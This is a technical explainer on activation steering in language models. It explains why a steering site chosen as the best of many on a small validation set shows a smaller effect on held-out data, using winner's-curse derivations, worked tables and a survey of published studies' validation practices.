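# Why steering effects shrink on held-out data when the intervention site was chosen on a few examples

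## How a steering site is chosen, and why its effect can drop on new examples

Activation steering changes a language model's behaviour by altering its activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer) while it runs, usually by adding a vector to them. Researchers use it to make a model more or less sycophantic, for example, or more or less likely to refuse a request, without retraining it. They also use it to learn how a model works, because a place in the network where a small change reliably alters the output probably matters for the behaviour.

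Each combination of layer and token position in a model is a possible steering site. A model has dozens of layers, and tokens are the words or pieces of words it processes, so there are many sites to choose from. Theory gives little guidance on which will work best, and the usual procedure is to try many of them on a small set of examples and keep the one with the largest effect. That site's effect then tends to be smaller on new examples. Part of the drop comes from choosing the largest of many noisy measurements, and part can have other causes.

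### Layers, activations and steering vectors

Most current language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the transformer as a stack of blocks that communicate through a shared channel, the residual stream. For each token, the residual stream holds a vector, hundreds of numbers long in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. Each block reads this vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in. The residual stream at a given depth is therefore the sum of the token's original encoding and the outputs of all earlier blocks. Steering papers usually call a whole block a "layer". After the last layer, the model turns the vector into logits, which are scores for each possible next token that determine the tokens' probabilities.

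Since later layers only ever read this running sum, adding one more vector to it is an easy way to interfere. The most common recipe for the vector is the difference in means. Researchers collect $N$ prompts $p_i$, each with one completion $c_i^+$ that shows the behaviour and one completion $c_i^-$ that shows its opposite. They record the activation $a_\ell$ at layer $\ell$ for both and average the differences:

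$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[a_\ell(p_i, c_i^+) - a_\ell(p_i, c_i^-)\right]$$

When the model runs on a new prompt, steering replaces the residual-stream activation $h_\ell$ with $h_\ell + \alpha v_\ell$, where $\alpha$ is the steering strength. A negative $\alpha$ steers the model away from the behaviour. A configuration is a site together with a strength.

### Activation patching

Activation patching overwrites an activation instead of adding to it. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the method as three runs of the model. The clean run uses a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and stores the activations. The corrupted run uses a similar prompt with a different answer, such as "The Colosseum is in". The patched run repeats the corrupted prompt but swaps in the stored clean activation at one site. If the model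 then answers "Paris", that site probably carries information about which landmark the prompt named.

Patching also works in the other direction, by inserting a corrupted activation into the clean run, and the two directions can identify different sites. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a behaviour that needs two components at once. Damaging either component destroys the behaviour, but restoring only one has no effect.

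Patching produces many candidate sites at once. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) builds a full map of layers by token positions for every example; for a 32-layer model and a 20-token prompt, such a map would have 640 entries. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish exploratory patching, a sweep that generates hypotheses, from confirmatory patching, which tests a hypothesised set of components, typically by patching many at once. They advise using a wider range of prompts for the confirmatory stage. That is good advice, but if a confirmatory experiment reused the prompts that suggested the hypothesis, chance effects in those prompts would still influence the result.

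### One experiment from start to finish

Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026) give an example of an ordinary sweep in *Sweep Less, Steer More*. For each of five behaviours, they had multiple-choice questions with two options, only one of which matched the behaviour. They split the questions into 300 for training, 50 for validation and 50 for testing.

They took contrastive pairs from the 300 training questions and computed one difference-in-means vector for each of 22 layers. At each layer they tried five strengths (1, 2, 3, 5 and 10), for a total of 110 configurations. They kept the configuration that made the model choose the matching option most often on the validation questions, then reported its accuracy on the 50 test questions. For hallucination in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the share of matching answers on the test questions was 0.36 without steering and 0.80 with the chosen configuration.

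The training examples are thus used only to build the vector, and the validation examples only to choose the configuration. The held-out examples (the test questions here) are used for neither, so they can give a fair estimate of the effect. The validation set is small for choosing among 110 configurations. With 50 questions, there are only 51 possible scores, so some configurations must tie, many others will nearly tie, and one or two questions can decide which is chosen.

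This kind of sweep follows Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA), which Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues presented in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023; later papers cite the 2024 conference version as Rimsky et al.). They built vectors for seven behaviours, added them at every layer with multipliers of 1 and −1, and measured the effect on 50 multiple-choice questions per behaviour. The effect peaked at layer 13 and its neighbours in the 7-billion-parameter model, and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the 13-billion-parameter model.

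Panickssery and colleagues called the 50 questions held-out, and they were not used to compute the vector. But they were used both to choose the layer and to measure the reported effect at that layer, which makes them a validation set in the sense used here. The resulting overestimate is probably smaller than it could have been, because all seven behaviours peaked at similar layers, so the choice of layer 13 rested on much more than a chance peak for one behaviour. *AmbiSteer* (2026) reduces the same risk by averaging over models and datasets before choosing a layer, although it then tunes the strength separately in each setting.

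Later papers vary in how they choose the layer or strength. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) follows the CAA sweep but keeps the layer with the most balanced effect in both directions. *LocUS* (2026) chooses the strength on a validation split and reports test results at that strength. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) warns that choosing the strength on test data "would inflate the results" and splits its questions in half to prevent this. However, it tuned over several random splits, so 12 to 15 per cent of the test questions had also been used for tuning.

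### Measuring the effect

Which site has the largest effect depends on the measure, and four measures are common. One is the logit difference, which is the logit of one answer minus the logit of another, for instance "Paris" minus "Rome". The effect is how much the intervention changes that difference. This measure detects partial shifts that leave the model's answer unchanged. However, Heimersheim and Nanda point out that an intervention that merely damages the model can lower the wrong answer's logit and look like an improvement.

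Normalized recovery rescales the logit difference (LD) for patching experiments:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

A value of 0 means the patch restored nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean behaviour. If the value is computed for each example and then averaged, an example on which the clean and corrupted runs hardly differ can dominate the average because its denominator is tiny.

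The flip rate is the share of examples on which the intervention changes the model's answer from one option to the other. It is easy to understand but coarse, because whether an example flips depends on how close it already was to the threshold as well as on how strongly the intervention pushes it.

For free-form text, researchers usually use another language model as a judge. Panickssery and colleagues had GPT-4 rate responses from 1 to 10 for the target behaviour. Hundia and colleagues noticed that strong steering often produces nonsense, which a judge can misclassify as hallucination, so they kept only configurations with more than 28 fluent responses out of 32.

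These measures can favour different sites. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) compared a measure of how steering changes the model's perception of a situation with a measure of the behaviour it elicits, and found that the two can disagree outright. Some measures also vary more than others from one example to the next, which affects how many examples are needed to choose a site reliably.

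### Two harms of a small validation set

Suppose there are $m$ configurations. Write $\theta_j$ for the true effect of configuration $j$, meaning its average over all prompts of the relevant kind, and $\hat\theta_j$ for its measured effect on the validation set. The sweep keeps the configuration $\hat\jmath$ with the highest $\hat\theta_j$. Two things can then go wrong:

$$\text{inflation} = \mathbb{E}\left[\hat\theta_{\hat\jmath} - \theta_{\hat\jmath}\right], \qquad \text{regret} = \max_j \theta_j - \theta_{\hat\jmath}$$

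Inflation (the winner's curse) means the reported number is too high. Regret means a better configuration was available. *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* (Cawley and Talbot, 2010) discusses the corresponding problems in machine learning. A high-variance selection criterion can lead to a poor choice of model, and selection can then bias the performance estimate. The term regret comes from bandit problems, in which a player samples several slot machines with unknown payouts. *Pure Exploration for Multi-Armed Bandit Problems* (2008) defines "simple regret" for a player who must recommend one machine at the end.

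An inflated estimate and regret can each occur without the other. If ten layers each flip the answer on exactly 30 per cent of prompts, regret is zero whichever layer is chosen. But on 20 validation prompts, at least one layer will probably flip eight or more answers instead of the expected six (the probability is over 90 per cent if the layers' results are independent), and the experimenter will report 40 per cent or higher. If instead one layer flips 50 per cent and the other nine flip 30 per cent, an experimenter who picks one of the nine because an earlier paper used it has a regret of 20 percentage points. The measured effect is still an unbiased estimate of that layer's 30 per cent, because the experimenter didn't use the data to choose the layer.

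An experimenter who picks the wrong layer on the validation set still loses the same 20 points, even if they report that layer's effect on a held-out set. Using held-out data removes the bias from the reported effect but doesn't correct the choice of layer.

If each $\hat\theta_j$ is unbiased and the sweep simply picks the highest score, inflation is at least as large as expected regret. The best configuration is among those compared, so the winning score is on average at least as high as that configuration's true effect. Subtracting the average true effect of the chosen configuration from both sides gives inflation ≥ expected regret. Very small inflation therefore implies that expected regret is also very small, but small regret does not imply small inflation, as the ten identical layers show.

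Regret is much harder to measure than inflation because it requires testing every competing configuration on new examples, not just the chosen one. Hundia and colleagues come close to measuring it for their shortcut, which picks layers from the geometry of the training activations. The shortcut's top-ranked layer recovered a median of 83 per cent of the gain available at the layer that won the full sweep, and the best of its top three recovered 97 per cent. The median accuracy gaps were 0.04 and 0.02, or two questions and one question out of 50. However, the layer they compared against was the winner on validation, which may not truly be the best.

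Regret sometimes hardly matters. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) scored candidate layers on 20 prompts per trait and got 0.589 for layer 14 of a Qwen model and 0.561 for layer 16. The study kept layer 16 because steering there produced more coherent text. If those scores are about right, this choice lowered the score by less than 0.03.

### Other reasons for a drop

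A smaller effect on held-out data than on validation data does not by itself prove that selection inflated the validation result. The most direct check is to run every candidate site, not only the winner, on the held-out set. Causes that affect all sites alike will also lower the average effect across candidates, so selection accounts for how much further the winner falls than the average. The experimenter must not use these held-out results to choose a new site.

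Researchers sometimes validate on examples they also used to build the vector. For instance, *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) tested each layer and strength on five questions sampled from the set that had generated the vector's contrastive pairs. A vector built from few pairs contains noise specific to those pairs and may work unusually well on them. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) provides indirect evidence of this noise, since the raw activation differences shrank and steering improved as the number of pairs grew. To isolate this cause, one can rebuild the vector from other pairs and score the same validation examples again at the same layer and strength.

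The new examples may also be of a different kind. Bajwa and Poesio built their deception vectors from factual statements under an instruction to be honest or deceptive. They held out a fifth of the facts for testing, and also evaluated on scenarios in which the situation alone makes a statement deceptive. Comparing a random held-out split of the original pool with the new kind of prompt, using the same configuration and measure, can show whether the change in prompts matters. A drop that appears only on the new prompts suggests that it does. In the smaller CAA model, the refusal vector affected answers to multiple-choice questions but barely changed the judge's score for open-ended answers (4.60 when subtracted, 4.62 when added). Both the format and the measure had changed, so the cause is unclear.

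Noise in a judge's scores makes a configuration fixed in advance look too good as often as too bad, so it causes no systematic drop by itself. It causes a drop only when the sweep keeps a configuration whose scores happened to be generous. Having the judge rescore the winner's saved validation responses shows how much of the inflation came from judging. Any excess that remains comes from the examples or from randomness in the generated text. Changing the judge or scoring prompt between the two stages is a separate problem because it can shift every score. Panickssery and colleagues caution that GPT-4's ratings are sensitive to the wording of the prompt.

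Finally, the held-out score also varies by chance. If a configuration's true accuracy is 0.80, the difference between its scores on two independent sets of 50 questions has a standard error of $\sqrt{2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 / 50} = 0.08$, so a drop from 0.80 to 0.72 can easily happen without any selection. The obvious way to check whether a drop was due to chance is to test the configuration on a second held-out sample of the same kind. Results from many behaviours or models also help, because chance raises held-out scores as often as it lowers them, whereas inflation in the selection scores tends to make the held-out scores lower by comparison.

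## What probability theory predicts when the best of many sites is picked

Suppose an experimenter tries a steering vector at 32 sites, each of which truly flips the model's answer on 60 per cent of prompts. On eight validation examples, any one site flips all eight with probability $0.6^8$, or about 1.7 per cent. If the sites succeed and fail independently of one another, the probability that at least one of them flips all eight is

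$$1 - (1 - 0.6^8)^{32} \approx 0.42$$

In about two experiments out of five, the sweep finds a site with a perfect validation score, yet that site will work on new prompts only six times in ten. Even when the best site's validation score isn't perfect, it usually overstates how well the site works. The best of the 32 sites flips at least seven examples in 97 per cent of experiments, and its average validation score is 92 per cent.

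Seldin (2026), in *Machine Learning*, compares this kind of selection to choosing an archer for a competition by letting every candidate shoot once. If enough poor archers try out, one will probably hit the bullseye by accident and take a better archer's place. But if very few archers try out, there may be no good one among them.

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, named the effect in decision analysis, where analysts estimate the value of several options and recommend the highest. The wiki entry *Optimizer's curse* quotes their simplest example, in which three options are all truly worth zero and the analyst's estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the recommended option falls short of its estimate by 0.85 on average, which is the inflation defined earlier. Machine-learning researchers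 call the same problem overfitting in model selection, which Cawley and Talbot study.

### Deriving the inflation formula

These examples assume that all options are equally good. Real sites differ, and then part of the winner's lead is genuine. How large a part depends on how much the sites differ and how noisy the measurements are. The simplest model uses normal distributions for both and makes four assumptions:

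- The true effects $\theta_j$ of the $K$ sites are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$.
- The measured effect of site $j$ is $\hat\theta_j = \theta_j + \varepsilon_j$. The error $\varepsilon_j$ is normal with mean zero and standard deviation $e = \sigma/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of validation examples and $\sigma$ is the per-example variability, the same for every site.
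- The errors are independent of one another and of the true effects.
- The experimenter keeps the site with the highest measured effect. The validation examples are of the same kind as the later test examples and played no part in building the vector.

A measured effect then has variance $s^2 + e^2$, because it contains both a real difference and an error. The winner is the largest of $K$ such numbers. Write $\kappa_K$ for the expected maximum of $K$ independent standard normal variables (mean 0, standard deviation 1). On average, the winner's measured effect is

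$$\mathbb{E}[\hat\theta_{\hat\jmath}] = \mu + \kappa_K\sqrt{s^2+e^2}$$

A site with a high score is probably both better than average and lucky. For normal variables, the expected true effect given the measured one is

$$\mathbb{E}[\theta_j \mid \hat\theta_j] = \mu + \frac{s^2}{s^2+e^2}\,(\hat\theta_j - \mu)$$

The fraction is the covariance of the true and measured effects, $s^2$, divided by the variance of the measured effect. The experimenter picks the winner by looking only at measured effects, so the equation holds for the winner just as it does for any other site. Multiplying the winner's average lead, $\kappa_K\sqrt{s^2+e^2}$, by this fraction gives the real part of the lead, and the rest is luck:

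$$\text{true advantage} = \frac{\kappa_K\, s^2}{\sqrt{s^2+e^2}}, \qquad \text{inflation} = \frac{\kappa_K\, e^2}{\sqrt{s^2+e^2}}$$

The true advantage is how far the winner's true effect exceeds that of the average site. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) prove a more general version for language models that rewrite their own instructions. They note that the expression for the true advantage is the breeder's equation from genetics, which predicts how much of the selected parents' superiority appears in their offspring.

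$\kappa_K$ grows slowly with the number of sites, from 1.03 for 4 sites to 1.77 for 16, 2.07 for 32 and about 3.1 for a patching map of 640 entries. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (Muehlhauser, 2011) gives the rule that with 30 options the disappointment is about twice the standard deviation of the estimates. This rule applies when the options are equally good.

Some papers use $\sqrt{2\ln K}$, an upper bound, instead of $\kappa_K$. The difference matters at realistic values of $K$. For 32 sites, the bound is 2.63, while $\kappa_K$ is 2.07. *On the cover time of the emerging giant* (2018), a paper on random graphs, gives the correction terms, which shrink very slowly as $K$ grows.

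*Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues, 2026) uses $\sqrt{2\ln K}$ to estimate how much the best of several useless prompt revisions would seem to improve a model. The estimate was 3.8 points for 9 candidates on 100 tasks and 8.3 points for 20 candidates on 50 tasks. The paper also simulates the same situation by centring real per-task differences on zero and randomly flipping their signs, which gave medians of 2.6 and 6.2 points. With the exact $\kappa_K$, the formula gives 2.7 and 6.3, so nearly all of the discrepancy came from the approximation, which the paper describes as an order-of-magnitude heuristic.

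If the sites are equally good ($s = 0$), the inflation is $\kappa_K\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, and halving it takes four times as many examples. If $e$ is much smaller than $s$, the inflation is close to $\kappa_K\sigma^2/(sn)$, and halving it takes only about twice as many.

Both the true advantage and the inflation are proportional to $\kappa_K$, so luck accounts for the same share of the winner's lead, $e^2/(s^2+e^2)$, for any number of sites $K$. Trying more sites inflates the validation result more, but it also tends to find a better site, provided the added sites are as good on average as the earlier ones, which is not true of the poor archers in Seldin's example.

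### A worked example with 32 sites

Take $K = 32$, $\sigma = 1$, $s = 0.2$ and a mean effect of $\mu = 0.3$. The effects could be changes in a logit difference, but not flip rates, because a quantity that is 0 or 1 on each example has a standard deviation of at most 0.5.

With eight validation examples, $e^2 = 1/8 = 0.125$ and $\sqrt{s^2+e^2} = \sqrt{0.165} \approx 0.406$. The true advantage is $2.07 \times 0.04 / 0.406 \approx 0.20$ and the inflation is $2.07 \times 0.125 / 0.406 \approx 0.64$. The winner's expected held-out effect is therefore $0.3 + 0.20 = 0.50$, and its expected validation effect is $0.50 + 0.64 = 1.14$. The same calculation gives the other rows:

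| Validation examples | Validation effect of the winner | Held-out effect of the winner | Inflation | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.14 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| 32 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| 128 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.07 | 0.04 |

The best of the 32 sites has an expected true effect of $0.3 + 2.07 \times 0.2 = 0.714$. Subtracting the held-out effect from this value, before rounding, gives the expected regret.

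As the validation set grows, the validation effect falls and the held-out effect rises. An experimenter with eight examples chooses a worse site than one with 128 but reports a larger effect, so a reader who compared the two validation results would prefer the wrong experiment. Choosing with eight examples is still better than choosing at random, since the winner's true effect is 0.50 and a randomly chosen site would give 0.30. Luck accounts for about three-quarters of the winner's measured lead with eight examples and about one-sixth with 128.

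Inflation and regret are also more closely connected than the inequality between them suggests. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, who study experiments that compare several treatments and deploy the best, derive an identity. For steering sites, it reads

$$\hat\theta_{\hat\jmath} - \theta_{\hat\jmath} = \left(\hat\theta_{\hat\jmath} - \max_j\theta_j\right) + \left(\max_j\theta_j - \theta_{\hat\jmath}\right)$$

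The left side is the winner's overstatement, whose average is the inflation. The last bracket is regret, and the other is the winning score minus the best site's true effect. With eight examples, the inflation of 0.64 consists of 0.43 from that difference and 0.21 from choosing a worse site. The difference is never negative on average, so inflation is at least as large as expected regret. This holds even when the distributions aren't normal, so the direction of the bias is much more certain than its size.

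### Errors that all sites share

The table was calculated as if the scores at different sites had independent sampling errors. This is rarely true of a sweep, because the experimenter tests every site on the same examples and compares every result with the same unsteered run. Some prompts are easy to flip at almost any site, perhaps because the model was already close to giving the other answer. If the validation set happens to contain many of these prompts, all the scores rise.

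In the example at the start of the section, suppose instead that half of all prompts are easy and every site flips them 90 per cent of the time, while the other half are hard and every site flips them 30 per cent of the time. Each site still flips 60 per cent of prompts overall. But the probability that at least one of the 32 sites flips all eight randomly chosen prompts falls from 42 to 27 per cent, because the perfect scores now tend to occur together, on sets with many easy prompts.

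Hu and Tang handle this by splitting each error into two parts, $\varepsilon_j = c + \eta_j$. The shared part $c$ is the same for every site, and the individual part $\eta_j$ differs. Adding the same number to every score doesn't change the ranking, so $c$ has no influence on which site wins. On a fresh validation set, $c$ also averages zero. Only the variance of the individual part, $e_\eta^2$, contributes to the inflation:

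$$\text{inflation} = \frac{\kappa_K\, e_\eta^2}{\sqrt{s^2+e_\eta^2}}$$

This is always lower than the formula for independent errors gives, because $e_\eta^2$ is smaller than $e^2$ and $x/\sqrt{s^2+x}$ increases with $x$. In Hu and Tang's experiments with rewritten instructions, candidates shared roughly half of their error variance. If steering sites shared as much, the inflation in the worked example would fall from 0.64 to 0.40 at eight examples and from 0.24 to 0.14 at 32. The choice of site would also improve, raising the expected held-out effect from 0.50 to 0.56 at eight examples and from 0.61 to 0.65 at 32.

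An experimenter who has saved the result for every example can estimate $e_\eta^2$. For each pair of sites, they compute the difference between the two effects on each example, then halve the variance of those differences. They then average over pairs and divide by $n$.

In a single experiment, the shared part $c$ can still make the validation score too high or too low, and testing more sites on the same examples won't show which. With half the variance shared and eight examples, $c$ has a standard deviation of 0.25, nearly as large as the average site's effect.

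### Neighbouring layers that behave alike

A shared error affects distant sites as much as adjacent ones. Adjacent layers usually have more in common than this error, because each block only adds to the residual stream, and a vector added one block later passes through almost the same remaining computation. If steering at layer 13 and steering at layer 14 flip the output on nearly the same prompts, trying both is hardly more likely to produce a high score by luck than trying one.

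Two equally good sites are enough to see how this works. Suppose their errors each have standard deviation $e$ and a correlation of $\rho$. The larger of two numbers is their average plus half the distance between them. The average error is zero, so the inflation is half the expected distance:

$$\text{inflation} = e\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{\pi}}$$

For independent errors this is $0.56e$. At a correlation of 0.9 it is $0.18e$, and at a correlation of 1 it is zero because the sites always have the same score.

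With more than two sites, Slepian's lemma similarly implies that the maximum of normal variables tends to be larger when they are less correlated (*A correlation inequality for the expectations of norms of stable vectors*). The Sudakov–Fernique inequality extends this to variables with unequal variances. The expected maximum grows with the typical distances between the variables (*Extrema of the two-dimensional Discrete Gaussian Free Field*, 2017). If all the sites are equally good, the inflation equals the expected maximum of their errors, so positive correlations can only bring it below $\kappa_K e$.

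The same conclusion holds when the sites' true effects differ, provided those effects have the same correlations as the errors. That seems a reasonable approximation for layers, since neighbouring layers have similar true effects and similar errors. Luck then still accounts for a share $e^2/(s^2+e^2)$ of the winner's lead, but the lead is smaller than among independent sites, so the formula for independent sites overestimates the inflation.

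In an extreme case, if 32 layers formed eight groups of four with identical results within each group, the sweep would compare only eight distinct candidates. Since $\kappa_8$ is about 1.42, the inflation at eight examples would be 0.44 instead of 0.64. Giummarra and colleagues likewise note that the effective number of comparisons among prompt revisions may be smaller than the number of candidates. Seldin also warns against simply counting candidates.

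Correlation between the sites' errors lowers the inflation. Similar true effects raise it if the errors remain independent, because the sites' measured effects then differ mostly by chance. If all 32 sites had the same true effect, the inflation at eight examples would be $2.07 \times 0.354 \approx 0.73$, higher than in the table. Random sampling of the steered text and noise in a judge's scores produce partly independent errors, since two similar layers can still generate different answers.

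If the errors are normal, the winner's expected error also has an upper bound that holds for any true effects and any correlations. The winner's error cannot be larger than the largest error among the sites, and *On the cover time of the emerging giant* gives a bound of $e\sqrt{2\ln K}$ on the expected value of that largest error. With 32 sites and eight examples, the bound is 0.93. It is too loose for correcting a result, but an experimenter can calculate it from $\sigma$, $n$ and the number of sites alone.

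A wrong choice also does less harm when neighbouring sites perform similarly. Cawley and Talbot drew 100 validation sets of 64 examples and 100 of 256, and used each to choose two settings of a classifier. The settings chosen with the larger sets were much closer to the true optimum, and many of the remaining misses fell in a broad region of settings that performed almost as well. An experimenter who picks layer 14 when layer 13 is slightly better has probably made a similarly harmless mistake.

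### Larger searches and repeated choices

Many sweeps also vary the steering strength. Hundia and colleagues, for example, tested five strengths at each of 22 layers, which raises the number of candidates from 22 to 110 and $\kappa_K$ from about 1.91 to 2.54. If the other quantities stay the same, inflation grows by at most a third. The real increase is probably smaller, because the strengths at a given layer all use the same vector, so their errors are likely to correlate.

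The normal model fits strengths less well than layers. A very weak intervention does almost nothing and a very strong one can ruin the text, so the added configurations do not come from the same distribution as the first 22. Mediocre configurations do the most harm because they are close enough to the best to be picked by luck, while clearly poor ones are rarely picked.

Cawley and Talbot show that a larger search can make the final choice worse. They compared two versions of a classifier on thirteen benchmark data sets. The simpler version had one scale setting for all input features, and the flexible one had a separate setting for each feature. The flexible version can reproduce the simpler one by making its settings equal, so with perfect selection it would never do worse. But the simpler version had a significantly lower test error on most of the data sets, and the flexible version did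 on only one.

On the data set called "heart", for example, the flexible version did better on the selection criterion (37.0 against 42.6, where lower is better), but its test error was 22.8 per cent, against 16.7 per cent for the simpler version. The extra settings had given the search more ways to fit accidents of the sample. Under the normal model, a larger search always finds a better candidate on average, but this result is a good reason not to rely on that when the added candidates are of a different kind.

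Some experimenters choose the layer first and then tune the strength at that layer on the same examples. Chance helped raise the chosen layer's score on those examples, and strengths that behave alike will share that error. In Hu and Tang's terms, the shared error $c$ no longer averages zero. Tuning the strength adds its own inflation to whatever remains from choosing the layer.

Reporting only successes is also a form of selection, even with a single site. Hu and Tang consider one harmful candidate whose true effect is $-e$, where $e$ is one standard error. If the experimenter keeps it only when its measured effect is positive, the kept results overstate the true effect by $1.53e$ on average. Naming a site in advance therefore gives an unbiased score only if the experimenter would have reported the score whatever it was.

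### Coarse scores, ceilings and uneven spreads

A flip rate on eight examples can take only nine values. Among the 32 sites that each flip 60 per cent of prompts, two or more tie for first place in about 59 per cent of experiments. The choice between them then depends on something other than the data, often the order in which the code tried the layers. A tie doesn't change the reported score, but breaking it arbitrarily adds to the regret if the tied sites have different true effects.

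The normal formula overestimates the winning score because it ignores the 100 per cent ceiling on flip rates. For these 32 sites, $\sigma = \sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4} \approx 0.49$ and $e \approx 0.173$, so the formula predicts a winning score of $0.60 + 2.07 \times 0.173 \approx 0.96$. The exact figure is 0.92, because no site can flip more than eight examples out of eight. The error is larger when true flip rates are close to 100 per cent. If every site truly flipped 90 per cent of prompts, the formula would predict a winning flip rate of 112 per cent, but at least one site would almost certainly score 100 per cent, ten points above its true rate.

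When scores are near the ceiling, low inflation is not evidence of a good choice, because a site that flips 90 per cent of prompts and one that flips 99 per cent will often both score eight out of eight. Logit difference has no such ceiling, so it can still separate the two sites if the one with the higher flip rate also has the larger logit difference.

The normal formula can also overstate the reliability of selection when candidate effects have heavy tails, as Hu and Tang found. In their experiments, a few rewritten instructions did catastrophically badly. Steering can have a similar pattern if adding the vector at certain layers wrecks the output. Those layers increase $s$, the spread of true effects, and with it the share of the winner's lead that the formula counts as real. But they had no chance of being picked, and their results don't show how much the leading sites differ. Someone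 who estimated $s$ from all the layers would therefore underestimate the inflation.

### One site far better than the rest

At the opposite extreme, selection causes almost no inflation if one site is so much better than the others that it scores highest on nearly every validation set. The result is then about the same as if the site had been chosen in advance.

Smith and Winkler (2007), in a *Correction to* their original article, give figures for three options whose true values are a distance $\Delta$ apart, in units of the estimates' standard error:

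| Distance $\Delta$ | Probability of choosing the best option | Expected disappointment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.07 |

The original 2006 article gave the disappointment as 0.22 at a distance of 1 and 0.05 at a distance of 2. Smith and Winkler attribute these low figures to an error in their simulation but don't describe it. The figures look like the gap between the winning estimate and the true value of the best option, which leaves out the regret from choosing a worse one. At a distance of 2, the analyst chooses wrongly 8 per cent of the time and nearly always loses 2 units when that happens. The expected regret is therefore 0.16, which is the difference between the corrected figure of 0.21 and the original 0.05. The curse fades more slowly with distance than the original figures suggested.

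With more sites to choose from, the best one needs a larger true lead to be picked. Suppose 31 sites have the same true effect and a 32nd is better. The top score among the 31 will be about $2.06e$ above their true effect, so the better site has roughly an even chance of being picked if its true lead is that large. With $\sigma = 1$, that lead is 0.73 at eight examples and 0.18 at 128. To be picked almost every time, the better site needs a lead at least two standard errors larger than that.

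## How many examples published steering studies use to choose a site

Steering studies often choose a layer or strength on 200 examples or fewer, and sometimes on as few as five. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) used five for each choice in *AxBench*, a benchmark of methods for steering a model to include a given concept in its answers. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) used up to 200 in *SteeringSafety*, which steers models on refusal, hallucination and bias and checks for side effects on other behaviours. They also note that earlier studies used anywhere from 12 prompts to over 1,000 in total. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) had thousands of responses per layer for one of their models, but compared only two layers.

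A study can still pick a poor configuration if it reports results on separate examples from those used to choose it, but the published score is inflated only when the same examples are used for both. The last column of the table shows whether each study used the same or separate examples.

| Study | Configurations compared | Examples used to choose | What the study maximised | Effect reported on other examples? |
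|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 14 strengths at a fixed layer | 5 instructions per concept | Judge's combined score for concept, relevance and fluency | Yes, 5 other instructions |
| Siu and colleagues | 8 or 9 layers, with 7 strengths each for some methods | 94 to 200 per behaviour | Score on the target behaviour | Yes, 474 to 1,000 |
| Hundia and colleagues | 110 (22 layers, 5 strengths) | 50 questions per behaviour | Share of matching answers | Yes, 50 other questions |
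| Panickssery and colleagues | Every layer | 50 questions per behaviour | Size of the steering effect | No |
| *Trait-space Monitoring* | Several layers per model | 20 prompts for each of 7 traits | Judge's preference, if the text stayed coherent | No for the steering scores, yes for the main result |
| McKenzie and colleagues, Gemma-2-27B | 2 layers | About 4,900 responses to 38 prompts | Rate of recovery from steering | No |

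### How much inflation these numbers allow

The normal model gives a rough scale for the inflation: $\kappa_K$ standard errors for the best of $K$ independent, equally good configurations.

The sweep by Hundia and colleagues scores each configuration on 50 validation questions, so a configuration with a true accuracy near 0.5 has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5/50} \approx 0.07$. Since $\kappa_{110}$ is about 2.54, if all 110 configurations had a true accuracy of 0.50, the best would typically score about 0.68, which is 0.18 too high.

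The real inflation is probably well below this upper reference, because the configurations differ in quality and their errors are correlated. Suppose any two configurations disagree on 20 per cent of questions, and each is right in half of those cases. The difference between them has a variance of 0.2 per question. Halving that, dividing by 50 and taking the square root gives an individual error of about 0.045, which lowers the reference from 0.18 to 0.11. The published accuracies contain none of this inflation because they come from other questions.

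*SteeringSafety* tests every second layer from 25 to 80 per cent of the way through the model, which is eight layers in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-2.5-7B and nine in Llama-3.1-8B. For the three methods that add a vector, it also tests every whole-number strength from −3 to 3, giving 56 or 63 combinations of layer and strength, including those with a strength of zero. The other two methods remove a direction from the activations and have no strength to tune.

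With 200 validation questions and an accuracy near 0.5, the standard error is 0.035. The upper reference is about 0.08 for 56 combinations and 0.05 for a method that searches only eight layers. The validation set for hallucinations that contradict the prompt is smaller, with three parts of 20, 28 and 46 questions, and its upper reference is about 0.12 for the additive methods.

Even these reference values are probably based on too many candidates, because Siu and colleagues discarded any configuration that changed the model's next-token predictions on harmless instructions by more than a fixed KL divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ). A strict filter can leave few configurations to choose from. For one method on Gemma-2-2B, no configuration for refusal passed.

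### Choosing on a few examples and reporting on others

*AxBench* covers 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in two Gemma models. Without searching over layers, Wu and colleagues steered at two layers of each model for which pretrained sparse autoencoders were available (tools that split activations into many features, some of which people can interpret). They did select the steering factor, which sets the strength. For every concept and steering method, they drew ten instructions and generated answers at 14 factors. They used five of the instructions to choose the factor and the other five to compute the reported score.

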